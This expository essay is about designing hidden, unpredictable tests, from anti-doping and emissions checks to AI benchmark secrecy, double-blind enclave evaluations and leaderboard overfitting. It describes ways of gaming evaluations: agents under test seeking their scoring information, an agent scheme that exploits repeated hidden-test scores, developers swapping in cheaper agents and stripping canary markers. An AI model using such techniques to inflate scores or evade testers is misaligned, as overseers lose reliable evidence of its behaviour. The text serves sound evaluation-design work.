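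Results from the 2024 Olympics fit the idea that competition tests come too late to catch many dopers. AP's *Paris Olympics anti-doping program found almost 50 cases* reports that the program found 40 violations among athletes expected to compete, then caught five athletes at the Games. The work before the Games covered a longer period, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of surprise alone.

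### Finding the athlete

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the common rules for international sport, requires the highest-priority athletes to report where they will be so that testers can find them without warning. Its rules will change on 1 January 2027, when WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect, according to Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*.

Under the new Code, an organization with authority over an athlete may demand a sample at any time and place. Between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., it should have a serious and specific suspicion of doping, unless the athlete has agreed to testing at that hour.

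WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing* requires agencies to put their highest-priority athletes in a "registered testing pool" and plan at least three out-of-competition tests a year for each of them. Before every quarter, these athletes submit their competition schedule, along with an overnight address and a main training location for each day. They also choose a 60-minute slot each day, between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m., and give the exact place where a tester can find them. They have to update this information when their plans change. WADA gives "Running in the Black Forest" as an example of an entry that is too vague. Some athletes have challenged the system as an invasion of privacy.

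Athletes choose the hour of their daily slot, but a test can still surprise them because they don't know on which days a tester will come. WADA says the slot is there to guarantee that a tester can find athletes once a day and to make clear when an absence counts as a missed test.

Testing only during the slot is still a weakness. Suppose a small dose is detectable for 12 hours and an athlete always chooses a 6 a.m. slot. A dose taken at 7 a.m. will be undetectable by the next slot, so even daily tests would miss it. WADA therefore requires agencies to attempt at least one out-of-competition test outside the slot, and recommends varying the place and season too.

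Testers don't phone athletes before a visit. If an athlete isn't at the stated place, the tester keeps looking and calls only in the last five minutes of the slot, as a last resort. If the athlete then turns up, the tester records how long they took to arrive and any sign that they tampered with their urine or blood in the meantime.

### Three failures in 12 months

An athlete in the registered pool commits a doping violation by accumulating three missed tests or reporting failures within 12 months. The penalty is a two-year ban. It can fall to one year if the athlete was less at fault, but not if last-minute changes of location or other conduct raise a serious suspicion that the athlete was avoiding tests.

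The tolerance protects honest athletes who get stuck in traffic or forget to update a report. An athlete with a 5% chance of missing each of six tests in a year has a 26% chance of missing at least one, but only a 0.2% chance of missing three or more.

It also helps dopers avoid bans. In the worst case, an athlete could dodge every test that came while a drug was detectable, and the agency would need three dodged tests in a year to impose a ban. For an athlete who is detectable on 60 days of the year, six random tests would then have a 6% chance of leading to a ban, instead of 66%. For one detectable on ten days, the chance would fall from 15% to 0.04%.

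In practice, athletes who dope can't count on odds this good, because an honest mistake uses up part of the allowance and hiding from a tester is a separate violation that normally brings a four-year ban. WADA also tells agencies to treat missed tests and suspicious changes of location as reasons to test an athlete more often.

### Choosing whom to test

WADA gives priority to target testing, in which the agency picks athletes based on their individual risk of doping. Warning signs include a sudden improvement, withdrawal from an expected competition and a move to a remote training site. Athletes who are injured or near the end of a contract may be more tempted.

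If 50 of 1,000 athletes dope and each is detectable on 60 days a year, an agency that can afford 1,000 tests would catch about eight of them by testing every athlete once on a random day. If the agency can identify a group of 200 athletes that contains 40 of the dopers, it could test everyone in that group four times, spread the other 200 tests over the remaining 800 athletes, and catch about 21.

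The drawback is that athletes outside the group have little reason to fear a test. They can also tell roughly how likely they are to be tested, because an agency has to notify athletes when it adds them to the registered pool, although it doesn't have to explain why. WADA retains some random selection, partly to deter doping, but prefers selection that gives riskier athletes a higher chance of being tested.

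### What old Olympic samples revealed

Under the Code, an agency may store a sample that tested negative and analyze it again later, as long as it notifies the athlete of any violation within ten years of the offense. Under the testing standard, agencies are to prioritize storing samples from medalists, record breakers and athletes with unexpected performances.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) carried out 4,800 tests at the 2008 Games in Beijing and later selected 1,053 stored samples for reanalysis, according to German Sport University Cologne's *IOC - Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*. The reanalysis led to 65 cases, of which 30 were in athletics and 25 in weightlifting. Five came from retests in 2009 and 60 from retests in 2016, according to IOC (2017). The 2009 cases came from a new test for CERA, a long-acting version of the hormone EPO, which increases the number of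 red blood cells.

The program for London 2012 was larger. *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), a report by the International Testing Agency, which now runs the Olympic anti-doping program, counts 2,727 retested samples and 73 violations, 36 of them in weightlifting and 28 in athletics. The IOC withdrew 31 medals, eight of them gold, and reallocated 46.

Most of the London cases involved anabolic steroids that the laboratory had missed in 2012. The body breaks steroids down into metabolites, some of which remain detectable much longer than others. After the Games, laboratories introduced a test for the long-lasting ones. An athlete who had stopped taking steroids early enough to pass the old test could still have these metabolites in a sample from competition day. The new method therefore extended the detection window for samples already in storage, much as if the athlete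 had moved from the ten-day column of the table to the 60-day one.

About 6% of the retested Beijing samples led to a case, compared with 2.7% of the London samples. The IOC and ITA chose samples by risk, and a larger program has to include more low-risk athletes, so the lower London rate doesn't show that doping fell by half. Cycling Weekly's *45 new doping positives after Beijing and London Olympic samples re-tested* reports that the first 1,243 retests from the two Games produced 98 positive athletes, or about 8%. In the second wave, 23 of the 30 athletes who tested positive from Beijing had won medals.

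What retesting finds also depends on how much laboratory methods have improved since the first analysis. ITA (2023) notes that the laboratory at the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro already had the steroid method that produced most of the London cases, but retests of the Rio samples have still found steroids. In January, ITA (2026) announced several more positives in samples that had first tested negative, and credited most of them to technical advances. In March, ITA (2026) added a weightlifter and said the retesting program was in its final phases. The ten-year limit for samples from those Games passed in August 2026.

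At the 2026 Winter Games in Milan and Cortina, testers collected 3,053 samples from 1,848 athletes, according to The Sports Examiner's *Intl Testing Agency says no Milan Cortina Olympic positives* (2026). By April, the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2026) had not asserted any violations based on those samples. It will store all of them for up to ten years, so the number of violations could still rise.

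### Why a later test can deter today

Let d₀ be the chance that the first analysis detects a drug, r the chance that the agency later retests a negative sample, and d₁ the chance that the new method then finds what the old one missed. The chance of catching the athlete in the end is

P = d₀ + (1 − d₀) · r · d₁.

A first analysis might catch only 5% of dopers. If the agency then retests half of the negative samples with a new method that finds 40% of the missed cases among them, the total share of dopers caught rises to 5% + 95% × 50% × 40% = 24%. The sample must be large enough for both analyses, but the agency doesn't have to visit the athlete again.

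Retesting also protects the content of the test unusually well, because nobody can leak a method that doesn't exist yet. A chemist can adjust a dose to pass today's laboratory test, but even the tester doesn't know what the laboratory will be able to detect in eight years.

But the delay weakens the threat. An athlete who wins at 30 and retires at 32 may not care about a ban at 38, though losing the medal could still hurt. If a penalty in eight years counts half as much to the athlete as one today, the 19 points that retesting adds in the example deter as much as 9.5 points of immediate detection. Athletes who deserved the medals also wait years for them, and the IOC decides on reallocation case by case.

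Some substances also break down in storage, and the ITA took the biological condition of the London samples into account when choosing which to retest. A new method can't find a drug that had already left the body when the athlete gave the sample. It also can't detect doping if someone has swapped the sample for a clean one.

A marketplace tester could store a frozen copy of each shopping agent and the records of its test runs, then re-examine both when better methods become available. Unlike a stored urine sample, the copy doesn't decay, and the tester can run it as often as necessary. Retesting would deter a developer only if the tester could still withdraw the approval or impose a penalty years later.

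### How much do the tests miss?

Testers sampled 4,150 athletes at the Paris Games and caught five, or 0.1%. Surveys suggest that doping is far more common. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) questioned 2,167 athletes and estimated that 43.6% of those at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and 57.1% of those at that year's Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous 12 months. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the drug tests at the two events were positive.

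Their method protects athletes who admit to doping. Each athlete privately thinks of someone's birthday, and the day of the month determines whether to answer the doping question or a harmless one. The researchers see only "yes" or "no", without knowing to which question. If two-thirds of athletes get the doping question, and half of the others should truthfully answer yes to the harmless one, the total share of yes answers is

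λ = ⅔π + ⅓ × ½,

where π is the share who doped. The researchers measure λ and solve for π. If half of all answers are yes, for example, the estimate is 50%.

If some athletes answer at random without reading the instructions, half of them will say yes, which pulls the estimate toward 50%. If 20% of athletes doped and 30% answered at random, the estimate would be 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% = 29%. Dopers who refuse to say yes lower the estimate. Ulrich and colleagues tried many assumptions about such errors and thought it unlikely that they had overestimated doping.

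*Hidden figures* (Petróczi and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on the earlier estimates. It reports results from a different anonymous method used at the same two events. That method gave estimates of about 21% and 11%, with wide margins of error, and reversed which event had the higher figure. The true figures are therefore very uncertain, but even the lower estimates are well above the share of positive tests.

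Doping can be common even when few tests are positive, because the survey covers a year and the test covers only the days on which a drug is detectable. If 43.6% of athletes doped and each doper was detectable on ten random days of the year, testing every athlete once would give a positive result in only about 1.2% of tests. The share would be even lower on competition days, since dopers time their drug use to avoid detection then. The positive rate is therefore a poor measure of how many athletes dope, and target testing makes it even harder to interpret.

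### What happens on known days

Air pollution monitoring provides direct evidence of how people respond to a known testing schedule. Many American monitoring stations measure air quality only once every six days, on dates known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data for the same areas and found that air quality was significantly worse on the other five days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard.

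Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the areas with the largest differences tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining.

Suppose an area's pollution is 12 units on an ordinary day, and polluters cut it to 8 on monitored days, which are one day in six. The official average is 8, but the true average is (8 + 5 × 12)/6, or about 11.3. More years of measurement on the same schedule would make the official figure more precise but no closer to the true average. Measuring on the same number of secret, randomly chosen days would remove the bias, because polluters wouldn't know which days to prepare for.

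The date would also have to be secret from anyone who might want to help the polluters, including the local officials who run the monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped working when pollution was expected to be high. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then checked more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. A random schedule doesn't help if an operator can switch off the monitor on a day with high pollution, so the tester has to treat missing measurements as suspicious, as WADA does with missed tests.

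*Slippery Fish* (Andrés González-Lira and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak, 2021) reports a field experiment in Chile that compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September, but market vendors often sell it anyway. The government inspected randomly chosen vendors, some on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one. The researchers also varied how often inspectors visited, and they sent mystery shoppers posing as ordinary customers to measure illegal sales.

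Inspections on a predictable schedule were less effective, as expected, but more surprisingly, more frequent inspections were also less effective. Each visit gave vendors another chance to learn what inspectors looked for. They learned to get around the inspections, for instance by hiding fresh fish or by freezing it and claiming to have caught it before the ban. An agency that adds unannounced visits may therefore also need to change what it checks and how.

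### Emissions tests on unannounced routes

Car makers, like vendors, can study how an inspector works. For decades, emissions laboratories ran cars on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, and in September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of using software that recognized the test. Days later, in a letter to manufacturers dated 25 September, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it might test any vehicle using driving cycles and conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. It didn't specify which cycles.

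The agency kept its emission limits and standard laboratory test, and added a check whose content and timing makers couldn't predict. A maker that had tuned its engines only to the published sequence now had to account for every ordinary combination of speed and temperature. Limiting the check to normal driving is important for fairness, as with the hidden range of a driving simulator, because almost any engine will pollute more if a tester chooses extreme enough conditions.

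Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment, in addition to the laboratory test, before they are approved. The rules set limits on things such as the trip's length, the mix of city, country and motorway driving, and the temperature, but they don't prescribe an exact route. Makers can therefore prepare for the whole published range but not for one sequence of speeds, much as with Euro NCAP's grids. They could still tune an engine to pollute more just outside the range.

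Approval tests still happen before most of the cars reach customers, so the EU also requires checks on cars in use. Makers and approval authorities test cars that customers have driven for up to five years or 100,000 kilometers. Under the Euro 7 rules, which apply to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026, the main period becomes eight years or 160,000 kilometers.

National authorities carry out market checks too. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 requires at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in a country the year before, and at least a fifth of the checks must concern emissions. A country with 2 million registrations therefore has to make at least 50 checks, including at least 10 on emissions. Ten checks are too few to cover every model, but a failure can lead to European Commission fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

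When testers use customers' cars, the source of the cars matters more than the secrecy of the test date. A maker can prepare a special car for an announced test, but it can't easily alter one that a customer has been driving for three years. A software company has more control over a product in use. If a shopping agent runs on its servers, the company can change it for every customer overnight, even after an approval test.

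A tester can handle this by approving a frozen version and then, like the mystery shoppers in Chile, buying through ordinary customer accounts on random days. Suppose the developer runs a cheaper, less careful version on 20% of days. Ten purchases on random days would have an 89% chance of including at least one of those days. Detecting the difference would take more purchases, because the less careful version still gets many orders right. The accounts must also look like those of real customers, or the developer could give them the careful version every time.

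## Running a hidden test without revealing it

Buying access through ordinary customer accounts hides that a test is taking place, but it also sends every scenario to the developer's servers. If the developer later works out which accounts belonged to the tester, it can read the whole test in its own records. A hidden test can also leak at other points, from when someone writes the first scenario to when the developer asks why its agent failed.

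### Where a test leaks

The people who write the scenarios are the first who could leak them. Suppose 20 authors and contractors can see the full set, and each has a 2% chance per year of leaking it, carelessly or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33% a year. If each person sees only a tenth of the scenarios, a leak is just as likely but exposes only that tenth. Confidentiality agreements can lower the 2%, especially if they also bar contractors from working for a developer at the same time.

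A tester can also let developers discuss the standard without showing them the questions. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how language models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists the model developers Amazon and Anthropic among the members of the working group behind the benchmark. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), working groups defined the hazards and what counts as a violation, but their members generally did not see the prompts, which data providers produced under strict nondisclosure rules.

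The tester usually sends prompts through the developer's API, the interface that lets outside software use the model. The developer can read these prompts even if the connection is encrypted, because its computers have to decrypt them to answer. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the tester can avoid this by running the model on its own computers. Companies rarely hand over unpublished weights, which are expensive to produce and could be misused. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

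Even if nobody at the company looks at the prompts, its servers may store them in logs that later end up in training data. Under a zero-logging agreement, the company promises to store nothing. The tester normally can't check this, and even an honest company could break the promise by accident, for example if a crash report includes the prompt that caused the crash. The tester's own logs need the same protection.

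Published examples can reveal hidden scenarios that resemble them. MLCommons divides the more than 24,000 prompts in AILuminate into separate datasets, including a practice set that it has partly published. Separating individual prompts may not be enough, because if an author writes ten variations on one idea and the tester publishes three, the other seven are easy to guess. The tester should keep all variations on an idea in the same set.

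After the test, the developer will want to know what went wrong. If an agent fails 40% of 500 hidden scenarios and the tester explains every failure in full, the developer learns 200 of them. The tester could instead report failure rates by kind of disturbance and illustrate each kind with a newly generated scenario that the agent also fails. This keeps the original scenarios hidden, although repeated scores can still reveal something about them.

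An agent with internet access can leak the test, for instance by typing part of a scenario into a search engine. It may also find the answers online. The research organization METR reported in August 2026 that agents under test had sought information about how they would be scored. A tester can give agents saved copies of websites or restrict them to a short list of live ones, and record everything they send out.

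### What a marker string can prove

Some benchmark makers put a canary string, which is a long random sequence of characters, in every test file, along with a request not to train on any file that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included it. The chance of guessing a string of 128 random bits, for example, is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

A model's ability to recite a test file's marker doesn't prove that it saw the test questions, because it could have learned the marker from a web page that quotes it. The evidence is stronger if the tester uses a different marker for each file and never publishes the markers anywhere else. Even then, the tester needs to compare the model's results with its results on fresh scenarios to learn how much the leak raised its score.

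A model that can't reproduce the marker may still have trained on the test questions. It may have seen the file too rarely to memorize the string, or learned the questions from a copy without it. A developer can also search its training data for markers before training begins. The marker is meant to help developers find and delete the whole file, but a dishonest developer can delete only the marker and train on the questions. The model can't reproduce the marker in either case, so checking for it doesn't show which the developer did.

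Hidden markers, such as arbitrary details in a scenario, are harder to filter out because a developer doesn't know which details to delete, although rewriting every scenario would work. For example, a tester could arbitrarily pick one of ten equally plausible street names for each of 20 scenarios, and later ask the model to fill in the missing names. A model that has never seen the scenarios should get about two right, and its chance of getting ten or more is about seven in a million. The tester can also use different street names in each contractor's copy to find out whose copy leaked.

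A conventional marker should stay in the stored files and out of the prompts the agent receives. Otherwise the developer could search its logs for the marker and find the whole test.

### Running the test on a computer that neither side can read

A tester and a developer who don't trust each other could give the test and the model to a neutral organization. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST began offering something similar in July 2026. Data owners submit test sets and developers submit models to a closed testing environment. The program is starting with models that process both images and text. Both sides have to trust NIST with their material.

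*TRUCE* (2024) compares the use of a trusted third party with confidential computing, in which special hardware does most of the third party's work. For a shopping agent, a test with confidential computing could go as follows:

1. One side rents a protected computer, known as a secure enclave, from a cloud company. The chips encrypt everything in memory with a key that they create at startup and destroy at shutdown, so the cloud company's staff can't simply read it.
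2. As each layer of software loads, the computer calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software. The chip signs these fingerprints with a secret key whose authenticity the manufacturer vouches for. The developer and the tester each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. Engineers call this check attestation.
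3. The developer uploads the agent, and the tester uploads the scenarios and the scoring program. Nothing runs until both have approved the code.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a pass rate for each kind of disturbance. It then shuts down.

Restricting the output protects the developer's weights and the tester's scenarios. Without a restriction, a dishonest scoring program could copy the agent's weights into the results. The developer shouldn't receive the agent's replies either, because a reply such as "I can't confirm that delivery, since the tracking number belongs to another parcel" reveals most of the scenario.

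Attestation shows that the approved software is running, but someone still has to check that it is safe. If the software is open source and anyone who builds it gets an identical file, the tester or an auditor can inspect the source and confirm that it produces the expected fingerprint. But the developer may not want to reveal all of its code. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest that the developer black out the secret parts and a program check that those parts use only functions from an approved list. If none of these functions can send data out of the enclave, the tester can approve the code without reading all of it.

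Outsiders can attack the hardware, so Trask, Messing and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has stolen the key behind it.

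### The Google DeepMind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests of what it calls a proprietary, frontier-class model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). In these tests, the tester can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small version in its series, so "frontier-class" overstates its capability.

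Two testers took part. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI used prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime that MLCommons had held in reserve from AILuminate and that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

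The tests ran on Google's cloud. Trask, Messing and colleagues report that AVERI's test used a protected machine, called an enclave, with one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Google sent the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its staff graded them. PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, handled the uploads and approvals. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

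The technical report doesn't include scores or the number of prompts used, and it gives the version of the AILuminate standard once as 1.0 and once as 1.4. Without scores, the pilot is evidence that two organizations can complete such a test with material they want to protect, but not evidence of how safe Gemini is or whether hiding the prompts changed its score. The main practical finding is that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. The report puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but takes this figure from an earlier NVIDIA publication.

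The secrecy also depended on Google more than the announcement suggests. Parts of Google's code for running the model were proprietary, and replacing them with open-source versions would have taken too much work. AVERI knew it could not inspect all of this code or have it checked against the approved list, and accepted the arrangement. The operating system's source is public, but outsiders could not rebuild the exact files because that requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

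Google was therefore the developer, the cloud company and the verifier. The arrangement lacked the separation between cloud company and tested party that is one of the main reasons to trust an enclave. It still protects against accidental logging much better than an ordinary API does. It would be a more convincing defense against a developer determined to read the prompts if it ran on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier and no uninspected code.

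### How it improved on the 2024 pilot

OpenMined tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used public stand-ins for the secrets.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
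| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google, which also owned the model |
| Code for running the model | Open to the other side | Partly closed to inspection |

In 2024, each side first published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real material. Preparing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call, and the participants spent only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the computer. The remaining 27 minutes were manageable for five rows and a public model, but reviewing a company's private code would take far longer.

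The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, which the 2024 pilot had not attempted. It was weaker in other respects, because the 2024 participants could read the code for running the model, and neither of them owned the cloud. Neither pilot showed how well the method works for the largest models, which need many processors. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about a model even if the messages are encrypted.

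Government testers are interested in the method too. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research project on tests in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential.

### A sealed test can still be wrong

If a test has faults, running it secretly in an enclave makes them harder to find. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench by reading its tests and the failed attempts. In the Google pilot, the developer could see neither the prompts nor the responses, so only the testers' side could do such a check. The tester therefore needs to have people try out the scenarios before uploading them.

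The developer can also submit a different model from the one it sells. Attestation identifies only the software in the enclave, and customers use a service that runs elsewhere. Even with the same weights, a shopping agent could behave differently if it had new instructions or payment tools.

The same technology could help if the live service also ran in an enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model this way and lets anyone check which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions are approved. A tester could compare these versions with the ones it tested, and a customer's app could block the connection if they didn't match. But a company that updates its agent every week would fail this comparison every week, so the tester would have to decide which changes are small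 enough to approve without a new test.

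## Reusing and replacing hidden scenarios

A company that updates its shopping agent every week may want a new score every week. Even if the test runs in an enclave that releases only the score, each score reveals a little about the hidden scenarios. With enough scores, the company can use this information to raise its score without improving the agent.

### How scores reveal the answers

A developer who knows none of the answers to a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no items can score about 60% by using the scores of earlier submissions. It first submits 100 sheets filled in at random and sees the score of each. It then flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%. For its final submission, it gives each item the answer that most of the 100 sheets now give.

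A random sheet gets 500 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼), or 15.8. A normal variable lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean on average, which here is 12.6 items. After the inversions, the average sheet therefore has 512.6 right answers, so a sheet has a 51.26% chance of being right about any one item. Among 100 sheets, the number that are right about an item averages 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that the majority is right is

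Φ(1.26 / 5) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. With k sheets and n items, the gain is about √(k/n)/π, as long as k is much smaller than n. Ten times as many items would cut it from 10 points to about 3. On new items, the final sheet would score 50%.

*The Ladder* describes a version of this attack that discards the bad sheets instead of inverting them. That version would reach about 57% here. In the paper's simulation, the score depended on 4,000 of 12,000 items, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The final sheet did well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

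A developer could get the same effect with an agent, which doesn't hand in answer sheets, by having it choose between two plausible actions according to a scrambled code computed from the scenario's text. The choices would be arbitrary but repeatable, and each version of the agent would use a different code. The final version would combine all 100 codes by majority vote, and it would score better on the hidden scenarios even though nobody at the company had read one. This fails if the tester draws fresh seeds for every run, because the texts then never repeat.

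### Fewer submissions and rounded scores

Kaggle mainly restricts how often a team can submit. With five submissions instead of 100, the attack reaches only about 52%. This protection depends on each developer having one account, since 20 accounts with five submissions each provide 100 scores.

Kaggle also rounds scores, but typically to the fifth decimal place, which doesn't change scores on a 1,000-item test. Rounding to the nearest 5 points would do little to stop the attack. Most random sheets would show exactly 50%, but about 12 in 100 would show something else, and those are the most informative. A majority vote among them would still reach about 58%. Rounding to the nearest 10 points would stop the attack, because a random sheet would show a score other than 50% only about once in 600 attempts. But an honest developer who improved from 66% to 74% would see 70% both times.

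### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder rule publishes a score only when it is clearly better than the developer's previous best:

1. The tester sets a margin, for example 2.5 points, and scores each submission privately.
2. If the score beats the developer's best published score by more than the margin, the tester rounds it to a multiple of the margin and publishes it as the new best.
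3. Otherwise, the tester shows the old best again.

If the best score so far is 50%, a random sheet has about a 6% chance of beating it by enough. After that, a sheet must exceed 55%, which fewer than 1 in 1,000 random sheets do. For most sheets, the submitter therefore learns only that the sheet was not much better than the best so far. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows at most with the cube root of log(kn)/n, whereas with ordinary scores it can grow with √(k/n).

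The proof covers the worst case, so its guarantees are weak for small tests. For 1,000 items and 100 submissions, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the best published score is within about 33 points of the truth, even with the best choice of margin. Guaranteeing 5 points would take roughly 280,000 items. The rule did far better in the simulated attack, where it left only a small bias. When Blum and Hardt replayed a real Kaggle contest with a version of the rule that sets its own margin, the ranking hardly changed. Multiple accounts are a problem here too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

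*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout for developers who also have a known set. The tester compares an agent's average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, the tester returns the score on the known set, which the developer could have computed. If they differ by more, the tester returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the tester stops answering.

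With a threshold of 4 points, a developer whose agent scores 82% on known scenarios and 80% on hidden ones would normally be told "82%". If the agent scores 95% and 70%, the developer would be told roughly 70% and use up one unit of the budget. A developer can therefore ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data, for which no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. When an analyst used an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 items to choose which variables to include, the reported accuracy was over 63%. The reusable holdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the truth. But the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. The proof's formula requires about 1.4 million hidden items for 100 questions and a tolerance of 10 points, even with a budget of one.

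A tester who only has to decide whether to release an agent can get a better guarantee by publishing just "pass" or "fail". Dwork and colleagues show that if a developer has learned b bits about the hidden set, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be on a fresh set. On a fresh set of 1,000 independent scenarios, the chance that an agent scores at least 10 points above its true level is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. After 20 one-bit verdicts, that chance is still at most about 0.2%. An exact score can take 1,001 values, so publishing one weakens the guarantee about as much as publishing ten verdicts.

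Few public leaderboards seem to use the Ladder or the reusable holdout, for understandable reasons. Contestants want to see whether a small change helped, which the Ladder hides. A leaderboard that stops returning scores when a budget runs out would also be unpopular. The Kaggle evidence suggests that ordinary contestants rarely overfit much anyway. Neither rule helps if the developer can read the scenarios in its server logs, which is often the greater danger for language models.

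### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gets new questions from its users every day, so nobody can memorize a fixed set of answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could still inflate their scores. They combined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. According to their analysis, a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had privately tested many variants of their models and could withhold the scores they disliked. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. The site had also dropped 205 models from its comparisons but officially listed only 47 as retired.

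Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that their policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company, capacity permitting. They also objected that the paper's simulation of gains above 100 points assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. They estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the best score by about 11 Elo points, and that fresh votes then remove the effect.

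The operators' figure is plausible. A rating from 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants should be overrated by about 14 points. A model with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6% of comparisons, so a lead of that size matters mainly between close rivals.

Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a variant that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added Meta's publicly released version as a separate entry.

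The rules have since become stricter in some respects. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a company seeking a score for early access must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Tests of public models can't be stopped once they have begun.

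Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and limit variants, for example to three at a time. The 2026 policy has neither rule. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares conversations from these tests with them to help improve their models.

### Reusing medical images

Software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays and other scans raises a similar problem, because expert-checked images are hard to collect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its position in FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which FDA still lists as final guidance. It is not legally binding. The agency discourages companies from reusing test images and encourages new ones whenever a company has retrained its software. A company that wants to reuse images anyway should show that this doesn't unreasonably bias the results, and FDA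 recommends these controls:

- The company draws test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- It retires images from outdated equipment or procedures.
- It sets a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case.
- A "firewall" keeps the images and detailed results from everyone outside the assessment team, especially the software's developers, who may see only summary results.
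- A log records who accessed the data, under what test conditions and with what summary results.
- Each new study uses new doctors to read the images.

The company also reports results separately for reused cases and for cases it has never used before. If the software does much better on the reused ones, the company may have tuned it to them. FDA acknowledges that these smaller groups give less precise results. With 200 cases in each group and a success rate near 70%, the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

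These controls are more practical than a mathematical guarantee, but they depend on the company policing itself, since it holds the images and employs both teams. The guidance doesn't specify how many uses count as small. An outside tester could adopt the same controls with fewer conflicts of interest.

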